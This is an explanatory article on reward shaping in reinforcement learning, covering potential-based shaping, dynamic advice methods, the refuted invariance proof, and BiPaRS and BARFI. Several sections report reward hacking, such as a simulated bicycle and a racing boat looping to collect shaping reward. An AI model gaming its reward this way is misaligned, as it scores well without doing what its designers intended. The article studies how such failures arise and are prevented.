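# How wrong shaping signals corrupt a learned reward during training

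## Reward shaping, learned rewards and what counts as corruption

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward represents the designer's goal. For example, a designer who wants a program to win at chess can give it a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Such a reward often comes too rarely for the program to learn from, so designers add further rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

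Researchers have known since the 1990s that a badly chosen shaping reward can teach the wrong behaviour. A wrong signal can do more damage when the reward is itself learned, meaning fitted to data or human feedback instead of written by hand, because the error can become part of the reward and remain there after the signal stops.

### A corridor of five squares

As an example, a robot starts on square 0 of a corridor of five squares, numbered 0 to 4. Each turn, it moves one square left or right, except that moving left from square 0 leaves it in place because there is a wall. Square 4 is the goal. Reaching it gives a reward of 10 and ends the *episode*, which is one run of the task. The square the robot is on is the *state*, the move is the *action*, and the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state is its *policy*. In larger problems, the policy is usually a neural network.

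The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with the reward for the second move multiplied by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, the reward for the third move by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.95, a robot that always moves right collects its reward of 10 on the fourth move, for a return of 10 × 0.95³ ≈ 8.57. A robot that bumps into the wall twice before moving right collects it on the sixth move, for a return of 10 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 7.74.

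The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, and here it is "always move right". Many algorithms find it by building a table that estimates, for each state s and action a, the expected return if the robot takes a in s and acts optimally from then on. The true value is written Q\*(s, a). If the table is correct, the robot only needs to pick the action with the highest entry for its current state. The states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, rewards and γ together define the problem, which is called a Markov decision process.

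### Why designers add rewards, and two ways to do it

A robot moving at random in a corridor of five squares soon reaches the goal. In chess, it would have to play whole games before getting any feedback. *Reward Shaping* (Wiewiora, 2017) uses chess to show why more frequent feedback matters early in learning. Rewards that come this rarely are called sparse, and learning from them can take a great deal of play. *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021) gives OpenAI Five as a reason to look for ways to speed up learning, because that program, which played a team video game, needed 180 years' worth of play for each day of training.

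Sparse rewards also make it hard to know which action to blame. Jette Randløv, a doctoral student at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, was teaching a program to ride a simulated bicycle. In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, an article in a Danish physics magazine, Randløv (1998) explained that the program may turn the handlebars a little one way, then the other, and back again, and then receive a penalty because the bicycle has fallen over. Some of those turns caused the fall and others may have delayed it, but the penalty is a single number that doesn't distinguish between them. Randløv partly blamed the sparse signal for slow learning. She also saw a large advantage in it, because the designer only has to specify which states are good and which to avoid, and doesn't need to know how to get from one to the other.

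The term "shaping" comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work on training animals, where the trainer rewards rough approximations of a trick before the trick itself. A designer who shapes a reward adds an opinion about how to reach the goal, and that opinion may be wrong. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox advises against shaping as a general rule and recommends that designers specify how to measure outcomes instead of how to achieve them.

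Such an opinion can reach the learner in two ways. The designer can add it to the task reward, which states the intended goal. If R is the task reward and F the shaping reward, the learner trains on R + F while the designer still judges the result by R alone. Or the designer can replace R with a learned reward, such as a neural network fitted to people's judgements of which behaviour is better. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, makes this the main distinction in a survey of the field and uses the word "shaping" only for the first case. The distinction matters because the mathematical guarantees apply directly only to addition. If a learned reward replaces R, it makes no sense to ask whether the best policy for R is still the best policy under the learned reward, unless someone has shown how the two rewards are related.

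Practice is messier. According to Knox, most reinforcement learning problems have only one reward function, with the goal and the hints already mixed together.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv's bicycle became the standard example of shaping gone wrong. The program first had to learn to balance. At each step it received the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars, and the angle, angular velocity and angular acceleration of the bicycle's tilt. It then chose one of nine actions, each combining how hard to turn the handlebars with how far to shift its weight. *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* gives the reward as −1 for a fall and 0 at every other step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The task counted as learned when the program could stay up for 1,000 seconds, a ride of 2.8 kilometres. This took about 500 falls on average.

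In the second stage of *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), the program had to ride to a particular place. Randløv and Alstrøm warned that this was harder than it might seem because the program had to solve two problems at once. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm acknowledged, in a passage reprinted by Behboudian and colleagues, that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

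A rider circling a loop that does not contain the goal gets nearer to the goal for half of each lap and farther away for the other half. Getting nearer earns a reward and moving away carries no penalty, so the rider can keep gaining reward by circling indefinitely. DeepMind (2020) describes the same failure in a boat-racing game, Coast Runners, where designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly and added a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. With that reward, the best policy was to go in circles hitting the blocks.

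The corridor is small enough to check the arithmetic. Suppose the designer marks square 1, which lies on the way to the goal, and pays 1 each time the robot enters it. The goal is three steps further on and still pays 10. A robot that walks straight there now collects

1 + 10 × 0.95³ ≈ 9.57.

A robot that steps off square 1 and back on again, for ever, collects 1 on every second move:

1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.9025) ≈ 10.26.

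From square 0, looping scores higher than going to the goal. The shaping is therefore misaligned, because the highest-scoring policy is no longer the best one for the task. A robot already on square 3 would still do better to step to the goal (10 against 9.74), but from square 0 the highest-scoring policy never gets that far. Giving more weight to future rewards doesn't help. With γ = 0.99, the value Randløv used for balancing, the loop returns about 50.3 and the goal only 10.7, because the loop keeps giving rewards while the goal gives its reward once.

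### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state is thought to be. When the robot moves from s to s′, add the shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem is that the policies that are optimal for R + F are then exactly the policies that are optimal for R.

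The proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Follow the robot through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting as usual. The first move contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second contributes γ times (γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), which is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and its second term cancels the first term of the move before. The third move cancels what is left of the second in the same way. After T moves only the two ends remain:

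total shaping = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends, the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the robot started, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. In the table of values, Q\*(s, a) becomes Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). This subtracts the same number from every action in a given state, so the action with the highest value stays the same.

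If Φ = 1 on the marked square and 0 everywhere else, entering the square now gives a shaping reward of 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95. Leaving it gives 0.95 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.95 because it comes one move later. Each round of the loop therefore adds up to exactly zero, so looping returns 0 and walking to the goal returns 8.57, as it did without shaping. Single moves can still earn a shaping reward, so Bahrpeyma cautions against reading this as "loops earn no shaping reward". The 0.95 on entry gives the learner its hint.

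Because of the γ in the formula, a penalty for leaving the marked square does not fully cancel an equal reward for entering it. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 20 for entering and a penalty of 20 for leaving. The penalty comes a move later and is discounted to 19, so each round of the loop gains 1. The loop again has a higher return than reaching the goal, 10.26 compared with 9.57.

The guarantee requires that the potential stay fixed while the robot learns and depend on the state alone. A potential revised during training needs a different formula and a more careful argument. A designer who wants to give advice about actions can use a potential Φ(s, a), but then the shift differs between actions. Behboudian and colleagues explain that the learner must add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates before it picks the action with the highest estimate, or it may pick the wrong one.

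The third condition concerns the end of an episode, where the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains because there are no further steps over which it could shrink to zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which a robot in a state with potential 0 chooses between two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first yields 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the robot does better to choose the first, even though its original reward is 0. At γ = 0.95, the totals are 950 and 109.5.

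Grześ had earlier proposed cancelling the shaping reward on the last move only, but found that this does not work because the potentials of the states just before the end can create the same imbalance. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops does work, because it cancels whatever reward the earlier potentials had added. The rule also applies when the designer cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps, which is easy to miss because the final state may look like any other. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that continue past it.

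Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which people often overstate. Potential-based shaping is *necessary* in the sense that any other shaping reward can lead to a worse policy in some task. That reward may still be harmless in the task at hand. In this corridor, if the bonus for entering the marked square is 0.5 instead of 1, looping returns 5.13 and walking to the goal returns 9.07. The best policy is still to walk to the goal, even though the bonus does not come from a potential. The same is true of any bonus below about 0.93. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises, for a given task, the full set of reward changes that leave the optimal policies unchanged. But a designer who knew the task well enough to work out the 0.93 would hardly need to shape the reward. The potential-based form is valuable because it is safe without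 such knowledge.

### Three effects of a wrong signal

Here, *corruption* means an error that a wrong shaping signal leaves in the reward the learner trains on. (There is also a formal model of corrupt rewards, in which the reward the learner observes differs from the true one in some states.) The error can have three effects, which need different remedies.

A wrong shaping signal can change which policy is best, as in the bicycle example, where the agent learned to ride in a loop. More training makes this worse because a better learner finds the loop sooner and follows it more consistently.

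A bad potential can slow learning by delaying convergence and wasting exploration, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same (Brown University course slides, 2024). For simple learners that keep a table of values, training with a fixed potential is exactly equivalent to training without one and starting the table at Φ(s) instead of zero. A wrong potential is therefore a wrong first guess that experience eventually overwrites.

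Neither potential-based shaping nor the starting estimates change the best policy, but both can affect how long a program takes to learn it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to cross a 25-by-25 grid from corner to corner. They used the true optimal value of each square as the potential, which should give the best possible guidance. With that potential, the right action always earns a shaped reward of exactly zero and every wrong action earns less than zero. When they started the table of estimates at 1 or at −1, the program had still not converged after 100,000 training steps. Every action looks worse than expected once tried if the estimates start at 1, so the program has to work through all of them, possibly several times. If they start at −1, a mediocre action found early can look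 better than anything untried, and the program repeats it. Starting at zero led to fast convergence but took many more steps to settle, and starting at 0.01 fixed that as well.

Müller and Kudenko describe another way a sensible potential can mislead in the short run. Because of the discount, a small step forward can earn a negative shaping reward. With γ = 0.95 and a current potential of 10, the next state's potential must be higher by more than about 0.53 for the shaping reward to be positive. The theorem doesn't address these short-run effects, because it concerns which policy is best, not how long a particular algorithm takes to find it.

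The third effect is that the error remains after the wrong signal has stopped. This happens only with a learned reward. If the corridor's designer writes the reward for square 1 by hand and later deletes it, R is the only reward from the next episode on. The robot may need time to unlearn its loop, but the reward now pushes it in the right direction. Suppose instead that a supervisor rates the squares and the robot trains on each square's average rating. She correctly rates the goal 10, but gives square 1 a rating of 2 a hundred times because it lies on the way. If she then stops rating, the 2 stays in the learned reward indefinitely and the robot keeps looping. If she realises her mistake and starts entering zeros, she needs 116 of them before square 1's average is low enough for the robot to prefer the goal.

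In Bahrpeyma's notation for rewards that designers revise during training, θₖ denotes the reward's parameters after the k-th revision. Each revision computes θₖ₊₁ from θₖ and any new information. A false piece of information used in one revision therefore stays in the parameters unless later information corrects it. How quickly that happens depends on the update rule and on whether anyone collects the right information.

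A designer who adds a shaping reward to R can still check the result against R, but one who replaces R needs another trusted reference, meaning a measure of success that the wrong signal cannot alter. Bahrpeyma lists human judgement and a held-out evaluator among the candidates. In the corridor, it would be enough to record whether the robot ever reached square 4.

Corruption is a fault in the reward, while reward hacking is behavior in which a policy scores highly on the training reward without doing what that reward was meant to measure. In the bicycle example, the one-sided reward was the corruption and riding in circles was the hacking. The reward of 0.5 in the corridor is also an error, but no policy can gain from it by looping, and a bad potential slows learning without giving the learner anything to exploit.

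Hacking can also occur without a faulty shaping signal if the task reward was wrong from the start. Knox and four co-authors looked for such mistakes in published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared the return for a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that never leaves its parking space. Nearly anyone would prefer the second outcome. In a toy version, the first car earns +1 for each of four stretches of progress and −1 for the crash, for a total of +3, while the parked car gets 0. Of the nine published reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the car that crashed the higher return.

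Whether that counts as corruption depends on what the designers meant by the reward for progress. If they meant it only as a hint about how to reach the destination, it corrupted the reward. If they meant it as part of the goal, the goal itself was wrong, and checking the trained car against that goal would not reveal the error. The papers seldom make clear which was intended. Thirteen of the 19 that the group reviewed used some shaping. The group managed to reconstruct eight shaped reward functions in full, and none came with an explicit statement of which part was the shaping and which part was the task.

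## Advice turned into a learned potential

The guarantee for potential-based shaping assumes that the potential stays fixed while the robot learns. Designers often want to revise it during training, because their view of which states are promising improves or because a person is giving advice. In 2015, researchers published a way to turn any advice, good or bad, into a changing potential, with a proof that the advice could not alter the best policy. In 2020, a second group, which included the 2015 paper's first author, showed that the proof was wrong.

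### Potentials that change during training

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, had already shown how a designer can revise a potential safely. Write Φₖ for the potential in force at step k. If the robot leaves state s at step k and arrives in s′ at step k + 1, the shaping reward must be

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s).

Each potential is the one in force when the robot occupies that state. With discounting, the first three moves contribute

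- γΦ₁(s₁) − Φ₀(s₀)
- γ²Φ₂(s₂) − γΦ₁(s₁)
- γ³Φ₃(s₃) − γ²Φ₂(s₂)

As with a fixed potential, the matching terms cancel, leaving only γᵀΦ_T(s_T) − Φ₀(s₀) after T moves, and the same conditions on the end of the episode apply. The terms match because arriving in s₁ and leaving it both use Φ₁(s₁), the potential s₁ had when the robot arrived. If the designer instead looked up both potentials at the end of each move, the second move would subtract γΦ₂(s₁), and the robot would gain extra reward whenever a square's potential fell while the robot was on it.

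Devlin and Kudenko found that a program could learn the shortest route through a maze even when its potential never settled. Some researchers had believed that a learner could not settle on a policy until its potential had. The shortest route took 41 steps, and the reward was −1 per step and +100 at the goal. Every time the program entered a square, they drew a new random potential for it between 0 and 50. In another version they drew it between 0 and the square's distance from the goal, which tended to reward moving away. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, the program learned the 41-step route in both versions, but more slowly than without shaping.

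Devlin and Kudenko also proved that a changing potential, unlike a fixed one, is not equivalent to any starting table of estimates, because the table is set before the potential's later changes are known. A wrong potential that keeps changing can therefore misdirect exploration throughout training, even though the best policy stays the same.

### How the advice becomes a potential

People usually give advice about actions ("go right here"), which is hard to express as a potential. Suppose a designer wants to encourage the corridor robot to move right and sets Φ(s, right) = 1 on every square. A robot that moves right twice in a row gets a shaping reward of 0.95 × 1 − 1 = −0.05 for the first of those moves. The two potentials nearly cancel, so the robot gets a small penalty for the move the designer wanted to encourage.

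*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues) proposed having the program learn the right potential. The expert can supply any reward A(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The program negates this reward and uses it to learn a second table of values, Φ, alongside its ordinary table Q. Each training step has three parts.

1. The program takes action a in state s, arrives in s′ and picks its next action a′. It then updates the second table: Φₜ₊₁(s, a) = Φₜ(s, a) + β[−A(s, a) + γΦₜ(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a)]. The learning rate β sets how far each update moves the old value towards the new evidence.
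2. It computes the shaping reward from successive versions of that table: F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a).
3. It updates its ordinary table with the task reward and the shaping reward together: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + F + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)], where α is another learning rate.

The method is known as dynamic potential-based advice. To see why it negates the advice, suppose that both tables start at zero, β is 0.1 and the expert pays 1 for a certain move. After the first visit, Φ for that move is −0.1. The next time the program makes the move, the term −Φₜ(s, a) adds 0.1 to its reward. With more visits, the bonus grows towards the full amount. Once Φ has settled, Φ(s, a) equals −A(s, a) plus γ times the average value of Φ(s′, a′), and rearranging this gives

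average of γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a).

On average, the shaping reward then equals the expert's advice, so the program is training on the task reward plus the raw advice. This is the same arrangement that made Randløv's bicycle ride in circles. Whether bad advice can do harm now depends on how the program uses its table to pick actions.

Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the shaping shifts the true value of each action by Φ₀(s, a), the second table's initial value. A program could correct for the shift by adding Φ₀(s, a) back before choosing an action. If the table starts at zero, there is nothing to add, so the program can pick the action with the highest Q. They therefore offered the method as a way to use any reward function with "the same guarantee" as ordinary potential-based shaping.

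Their experiments seemed to support this. In the first, a program had to cross a 20-by-20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, with a reward only at the goal and a limit of 10,000 steps per episode. The advice added a reward of 1 for every move right or down. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes, a program that received this advice as plain extra reward got worse over time because it learned to keep collecting the advice reward without reaching the goal. A program that received the same advice through the second table learned much faster than one with no advice.

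The other task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 10,000 steps. The advice gave a reward of 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. In the last tenth of training, programs kept the pole up for an average of 9,982 steps with converted advice, 9,511 with the advice as plain extra reward, and 5,115 with no advice. These averages use the discount factor (γ) that suited each method best. With γ set to 0.8 for all three, the averages were 8,662, 6,357 and 5,115, respectively.

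Neither task tested the safety claim, because the advice was good in both. Harutyunyan and colleagues noted that endless reward-collecting does little harm in pole balancing, where the goal is to keep going as long as possible. The grid result may not be stronger evidence, even though the raw advice did trap the program there. The converted advice equals the raw advice only after Φ has settled, and runs of 100 episodes may have been too short for that.

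### Where the proof fails

Behboudian (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, traced the error to the point at which the sum of shaping rewards begins. Harutyunyan and colleagues started the sum at time 0, where the cancellation leaves −Φ₀(s, a). That is correct for the first action of training. But the program has to choose an action at every step, and at time t only the rewards from t onwards are still to come. Their sum is −Φₜ(s, a), so the program's estimates approach

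Q\*(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a).

The potential here depends on the action as well as the state, so each action can lose a different amount. The shift would be harmless if the potential depended only on the state, as in Devlin and Kudenko's theorem.

In the corridor example, moving right from square 3 reaches the goal and is worth 10, while moving left and then coming back is worth 10 × 0.95² ≈ 9.03. Suppose a mistaken expert has rewarded moving left, so that Φ(3, left) has fallen to −2 while Φ(3, right) is still 0. The shaped values are then 10 for right and 9.03 + 2 = 11.03 for left, so a program that picks the highest value moves left, away from the goal. Adding the current Φ back restores the original values of 10 and 9.03, but adding Φ₀ back changes nothing because Φ₀ is zero. Starting the table at zero therefore protects the program only until the advice begins to change the table.

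The error also persists after the advice ends. If the expert stops rewarding moves to the left, Φ(3, left) returns towards zero only as the robot moves left from square 3 again, because the program updates an entry only when the robot takes that action in that square.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the failure on a two-by-two grid. The program received 1 for reaching the goal square and 0 otherwise, with at most 100 steps per episode and γ = 0.3. A bad expert gave a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. Both tables started at zero, as the original proof required, and the rate of random exploration fell from 0.1 to 0. Over 50 runs, the program with dynamic potential-based advice did not learn the shortest route. Raising the initial exploration rate to 0.3 or 0.5 did not help, so the failure was not just a result of stopping exploration too early. When the program added the current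 Φₜ(s, a) back before choosing each action, it learned the shortest route despite the bad advice.

### What the correction costs

The corrected method is safe, but it loses the faster learning that made advice useful. Behboudian and colleagues repeated the two-by-two experiment with a good expert, who gave a reward of 1 for each move towards the goal. The uncorrected program did well with this advice, and the group also reproduced its faster learning on the large grid and in pole balancing. The corrected program eventually found the best route but, to the researchers' surprise, took longer than a program with no advice.

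They attributed the slowdown to the correction using the latest value of Φ, while the estimates in Q contain shaping rewards based on earlier values. Because the method negates the advice, good advice makes Φ more and more negative for the right actions. For the move the expert recommended from one of the squares, Φ was −0.29 after 10 episodes, −0.84 after 20 and −0.97 after 30. An estimate that still reflected the value at episode 10 would contain a bonus of 0.29 for this move. At episode 20, the correction would add −0.84, leaving a net penalty of 0.55 on the recommended move. The corrected program started to find the best route only after about 50 episodes, when Φ had nearly stopped changing.

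Even without the mismatch, the advice probably would not have helped much. If the estimates equal Q\*(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a) and the program adds Φₜ(s, a) back, it chooses by Q\*(s, a), as it would without advice. A fixed potential over actions can help early on, when Q is empty and the potential alone decides the choice. In this method, the second table is also empty at that point, and as it fills, its negative entries lower the scores of the recommended actions.

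### Keeping the advice out of the reward

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping. The program again keeps two tables, but it learns Q from the task reward alone. It learns Φ from the advice, which it no longer needs to negate, and uses it only to choose actions. At each step it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every episode until it reaches zero. With C = 50, the advice influences the program for 50 episodes. After that, the program chooses actions using Q, which has never contained any advice, so under the usual conditions for this kind of learning it converges to the best policy for the task. Bad advice can waste the early episodes by sending the program to the wrong places, but it leaves no error in the reward.

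On the two-by-two grid, the program found the shortest route with the bad expert and learned slightly faster with the good one. The group tried values of C from 5 to 50. The shortest fade worked best with bad advice and the longest with good advice. Even with bad advice and C = 50, the program found the best route soon after the advice faded out.

They also tested the method with good advice on three larger tasks: the 20-by-20 grid, pole balancing with a limit of 200 steps, and a task in which an underpowered car must roll back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. The method learned faster on these tasks than both a program without advice and the corrected version of the older method. The best values of C were 100, 200 and 500. They did not try bad advice on these tasks, so the evidence that the method recovers from bad advice comes from a grid of four squares and the convergence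 argument. That argument concerns the long run and puts no limit on how much time bad advice can waste before it fades.

The method also needs someone to choose C. Behboudian and colleagues chose it by comparing learning curves after training, separately for good and bad advice. But a designer who knew beforehand that the advice was bad would not use the advice at all. Satsangi and Behboudian (2023) made this criticism themselves in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping* and replaced the schedule with a test. At the start of each episode, the program chooses to follow either Q or Φ for the whole episode, then records the task reward it earned.

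A program that favours whichever of the advice and Q has earned more so far can get stuck following mediocre advice. Such advice earns a decent return from the first episode, while Q earns little until it has been trained, so the program may take a long time to discover that Q would eventually have done better. In the simplest of the proposed remedies, the program picks between the two at random with equal probability until the average return from the advice falls below the average from Q. It then drops the advice for good. Bad luck can make it drop good advice, but it never drops Q, so it can still learn the best policy. The test works because it uses the task reward as a trusted reference.

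Bahrpeyma sorts methods into five classes by their guarantees, from exact preservation of the best policy down to empirical support alone. Dynamic potential-based advice is in the bottom class because the claim that it preserves the best policy exactly was refuted. Policy invariant explicit shaping is in the second class, for methods that recover the original best policy in the long run. Bahrpeyma doesn't count it as reward shaping, because it doesn't change the reward.

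### Potentials in current systems

The refutation concerned potentials that depend on the action. Bahrpeyma identifies two more problems that can arise in current systems even when the potential depends only on the state.

Several methods use the learner's current estimate of each state's value as the potential, so the potential depends on the learner's own parameters and changes whenever it learns. If the potential depended only on time, a designer could treat time as part of the state and apply the theorem to the enlarged problem. The same approach works for a potential based on a running summary of experience, such as how often the learner has visited each state, provided that the summary contains everything needed to predict its own next value.

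If a neural network computes the potential, the enlarged state would have to include the network's parameters and possibly the stored data it trains on. The shaping terms along any single run still cancel if the program pairs them correctly. But the same move from the same state can earn a different shaping reward depending on what the network has learned, so the reward is no longer a fixed function of the original states and actions. Bahrpeyma warns that a proof for the enlarged problem does not show that the original problem's best policy is preserved.

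The other problem arises when programs reuse old moves. Many deep learning programs store their past moves in a *replay buffer* and train on them again later to learn more from each one. By then, the potential may have changed. If the program keeps the old potential for the state it left but looks up the new one for the state it entered, the potential terms no longer cancel.

In the corridor, suppose square 1 had a potential of 1 when the robot made its moves, and the designer has since raised it to 3. All other squares have a potential of 0. If the shaping reward uses the new potential for the square the robot enters and the old one for the square it leaves, stepping onto square 1 gives 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, and stepping off gives −1, or −0.95 after discounting. Each round of the loop therefore gains 1.90, and repeating it forever returns 1.90/(1 − 0.9025) ≈ 19.5. Walking straight to the goal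 returns only 8.57 + 1.90 ≈ 10.5, so the robot again prefers the loop, even though the old and new potentials are both valid.

The program can avoid this by recomputing both potentials from the current version whenever it replays a move. Stepping off square 1 then incurs a penalty of 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, and the loop gains nothing. Until the next revision, the program is training with an ordinary fixed potential, so the original theorem applies. Each revision changes the potential, and the program has to adjust the estimates it has already learned. The best policy stays the same across revisions, but neither theorem establishes that a neural network will find it while its training targets keep changing.

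## Learning how much weight a shaping signal deserves

Policy invariant explicit shaping phases out all advice, good or bad, on the same schedule. A designer who doesn't know how good a shaping reward is can instead have the program learn how much weight to give it. This is a *bi-level optimisation* problem, meaning one optimisation nested inside another. The inner loop trains the policy on the task reward plus the weighted shaping reward, and the outer loop adjusts the weight so that the resulting policy earns more task reward.

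### A weight for every state and action

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, applied this idea to shaping rewards that a designer has already written. Their method, BiPaRS, trains the policy on

r(s, a) + z(s, a)·f(s, a),

where r is the task reward, f is the designer's shaping reward and z is a weight that a small neural network computes for each state and action. A weight of 1 gives plain addition, a weight of 0 ignores the shaping, and a negative weight reverses it.

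The weight z affects the task return only through the policy. To find which way to move z, the outer loop of BiPaRS therefore multiplies two quantities: how much a slightly different weight would have changed the latest policy update, and how much that change in the policy would change the task return.

As an example, suppose the corridor robot is on square 3, where moving right is worth 10 and moving left about 9.03, and it moves left half the time. A mistaken designer adds a shaping reward of 2 for moving left. With a weight of 1, moving left appears to be worth 11.03, so training makes it more likely. If a single number controls the robot's choice and the learning rate is 1, one update has these effects:

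| Weight on the shaping | Chance of moving left after one update |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56.4% |
| 0.9 | 55.1% |
| 0 | 43.9% |
| −1 | 32.2% |

Moving left lowers the task return, so the outer loop reduces the weight. The reduction can continue below zero, because the robot learns to move right sooner with a negative weight than with no shaping. Once the program has learned to reverse a reliably wrong signal, that signal is as useful as a reliably correct one.

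Hu and colleagues tested three ways of estimating the outer gradient. The first, which takes the least computation, gives the policy the weights as an extra input and measures how its choices change with them. The second differentiates through the latest policy update, as in the example. The third, which takes the most computation, also tracks how earlier weights affected earlier updates, which requires second derivatives. To make the third method practical for a simulated humanoid robot, they had to shrink the policy network and drop the second-derivative term.

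### Harmful shaping in cart-pole

The main test was cart-pole, the pole-balancing task, with a limit of 200 steps. The task reward was −1 if the pole fell and 0 otherwise. Hu and colleagues added a harmful shaping reward of −0.1 whenever the pole's tilt became smaller. All weights started at 1, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

In the version where the program chooses how hard to push, simply adding the shaping signal to the reward kept the pole up only briefly throughout training, as did dynamic potential-based advice. The BiPaRS variant that needs the least computation kept it up for about 130 steps. By learning negative weights for the signal, the other two variants came close to 180 steps, about as many as a program trained without shaping. A new program given the learned weights learned faster than the program without shaping and ended up with a better policy.

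A weakness of this result is that Hu and colleagues chose the learning rate for the weights knowing that the shaping was harmful. They set it 50 times higher than in the test with good shaping, so that the weights would move quickly away from 1. A designer unsure whether the shaping was good would not know which rate to use.

Cart-pole also did not need a separate weight for every situation. The shaping was either always good or always bad, and in both cases learning was faster and better with a single global weight than with BiPaRS. In a further test, the shaping was helpful when the pole leaned right and harmful when it leaned left. BiPaRS then did best, and the single weight did worse than before because no one value is right for both sides.

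The BiPaRS experiments also included simulated robots trained with a shaping reward for using little force at the joints, which can conflict with moving well. On a one-legged hopping robot, two BiPaRS variants first reduced the force and then increased it again, and by the end of training they performed far better than simply adding the shaping reward to the task reward.

### BARFI and the implicit gradient

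Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, let the outer loop rebuild more of the reward. Their method, BARFI, trains the policy on

b(s) + u(s)·r(s, a) + z(s)·f(s, a).

The outer loop learns all three functions of the state, so it can add its own reward through b, rescale the task reward through u and reweight the shaping through z. It also learns the inner loop's discount factor, with a penalty on high values. Without the penalty, ignoring the shaping would often be as good a solution as using it. The penalty favours rewards that give prompt feedback, because only those let a learner with a low discount factor do well on the task.

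BARFI also calculates the outer gradient differently. A change in the weights may have its full effect only after many policy updates. A program could store every update and differentiate back through all of them, but the memory this takes grows with the number of updates. BARFI instead assumes that inner training has finished, so that the average policy update is zero. If a weight then changes slightly, the update is no longer zero, and the policy shifts until it is zero again. The size of the shift is

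(how much the new weight disturbs the update) ÷ (how strongly the update pulls the policy back).

This is the *implicit gradient*, which depends only on the final parameters, not on the updates that led to them. For a neural network, the second quantity is a large matrix of second derivatives. BARFI approximates the division with a short series of less demanding calculations, so time and memory grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

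In the corridor, a weight of 0.4875 on the mistaken reward makes both moves from square 3 look equally good. Suppose training also includes a mild penalty on large policy parameters, so that the robot settles at a 50% chance of moving left. Raising the weight by 0.1 changes the update by 0.05. If the penalty pulls the robot's parameter toward zero with a strength of 0.25, the parameter shifts by 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, and the chance of moving left rises to about 55%.

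The penalty on policy parameters matters because a small change in a reward often leaves the best policy unchanged. In the corridor, looping is still the best policy when the bonus for square 1 drops from 2 to 1.9, as it is for any bonus above about 0.93. The gradient is then zero, so the outer loop can't use it to adjust the reward. Gupta and colleagues therefore penalise large policy parameters, or reward some randomness in the policy, so that behaviour changes gradually as the reward changes.

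### How BARFI compared with simpler methods

Gupta and colleagues compared BARFI with plain addition and with a potential-style method on two tasks. In CartPole, the highest score was 500. The good shaping gave 5 for matching the push of a well-tuned controller and −1 for any other push, and the bad shaping reversed both signs. In MountainCar, the hill-climbing task, the reward was 1 at the top and 0 otherwise. The good shaping rewarded accelerating in the direction of travel, which builds energy. The partly good shaping rewarded speed.

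| Method | CartPole, good shaping | CartPole, bad shaping | MountainCar, good shaping | MountainCar, partly good shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Plain addition | 498.9 | 9.04 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-style | 8.98 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Compared with plain addition in CartPole, BARFI lost about 12 points when the shaping was good and gained about 466 when it was bad.

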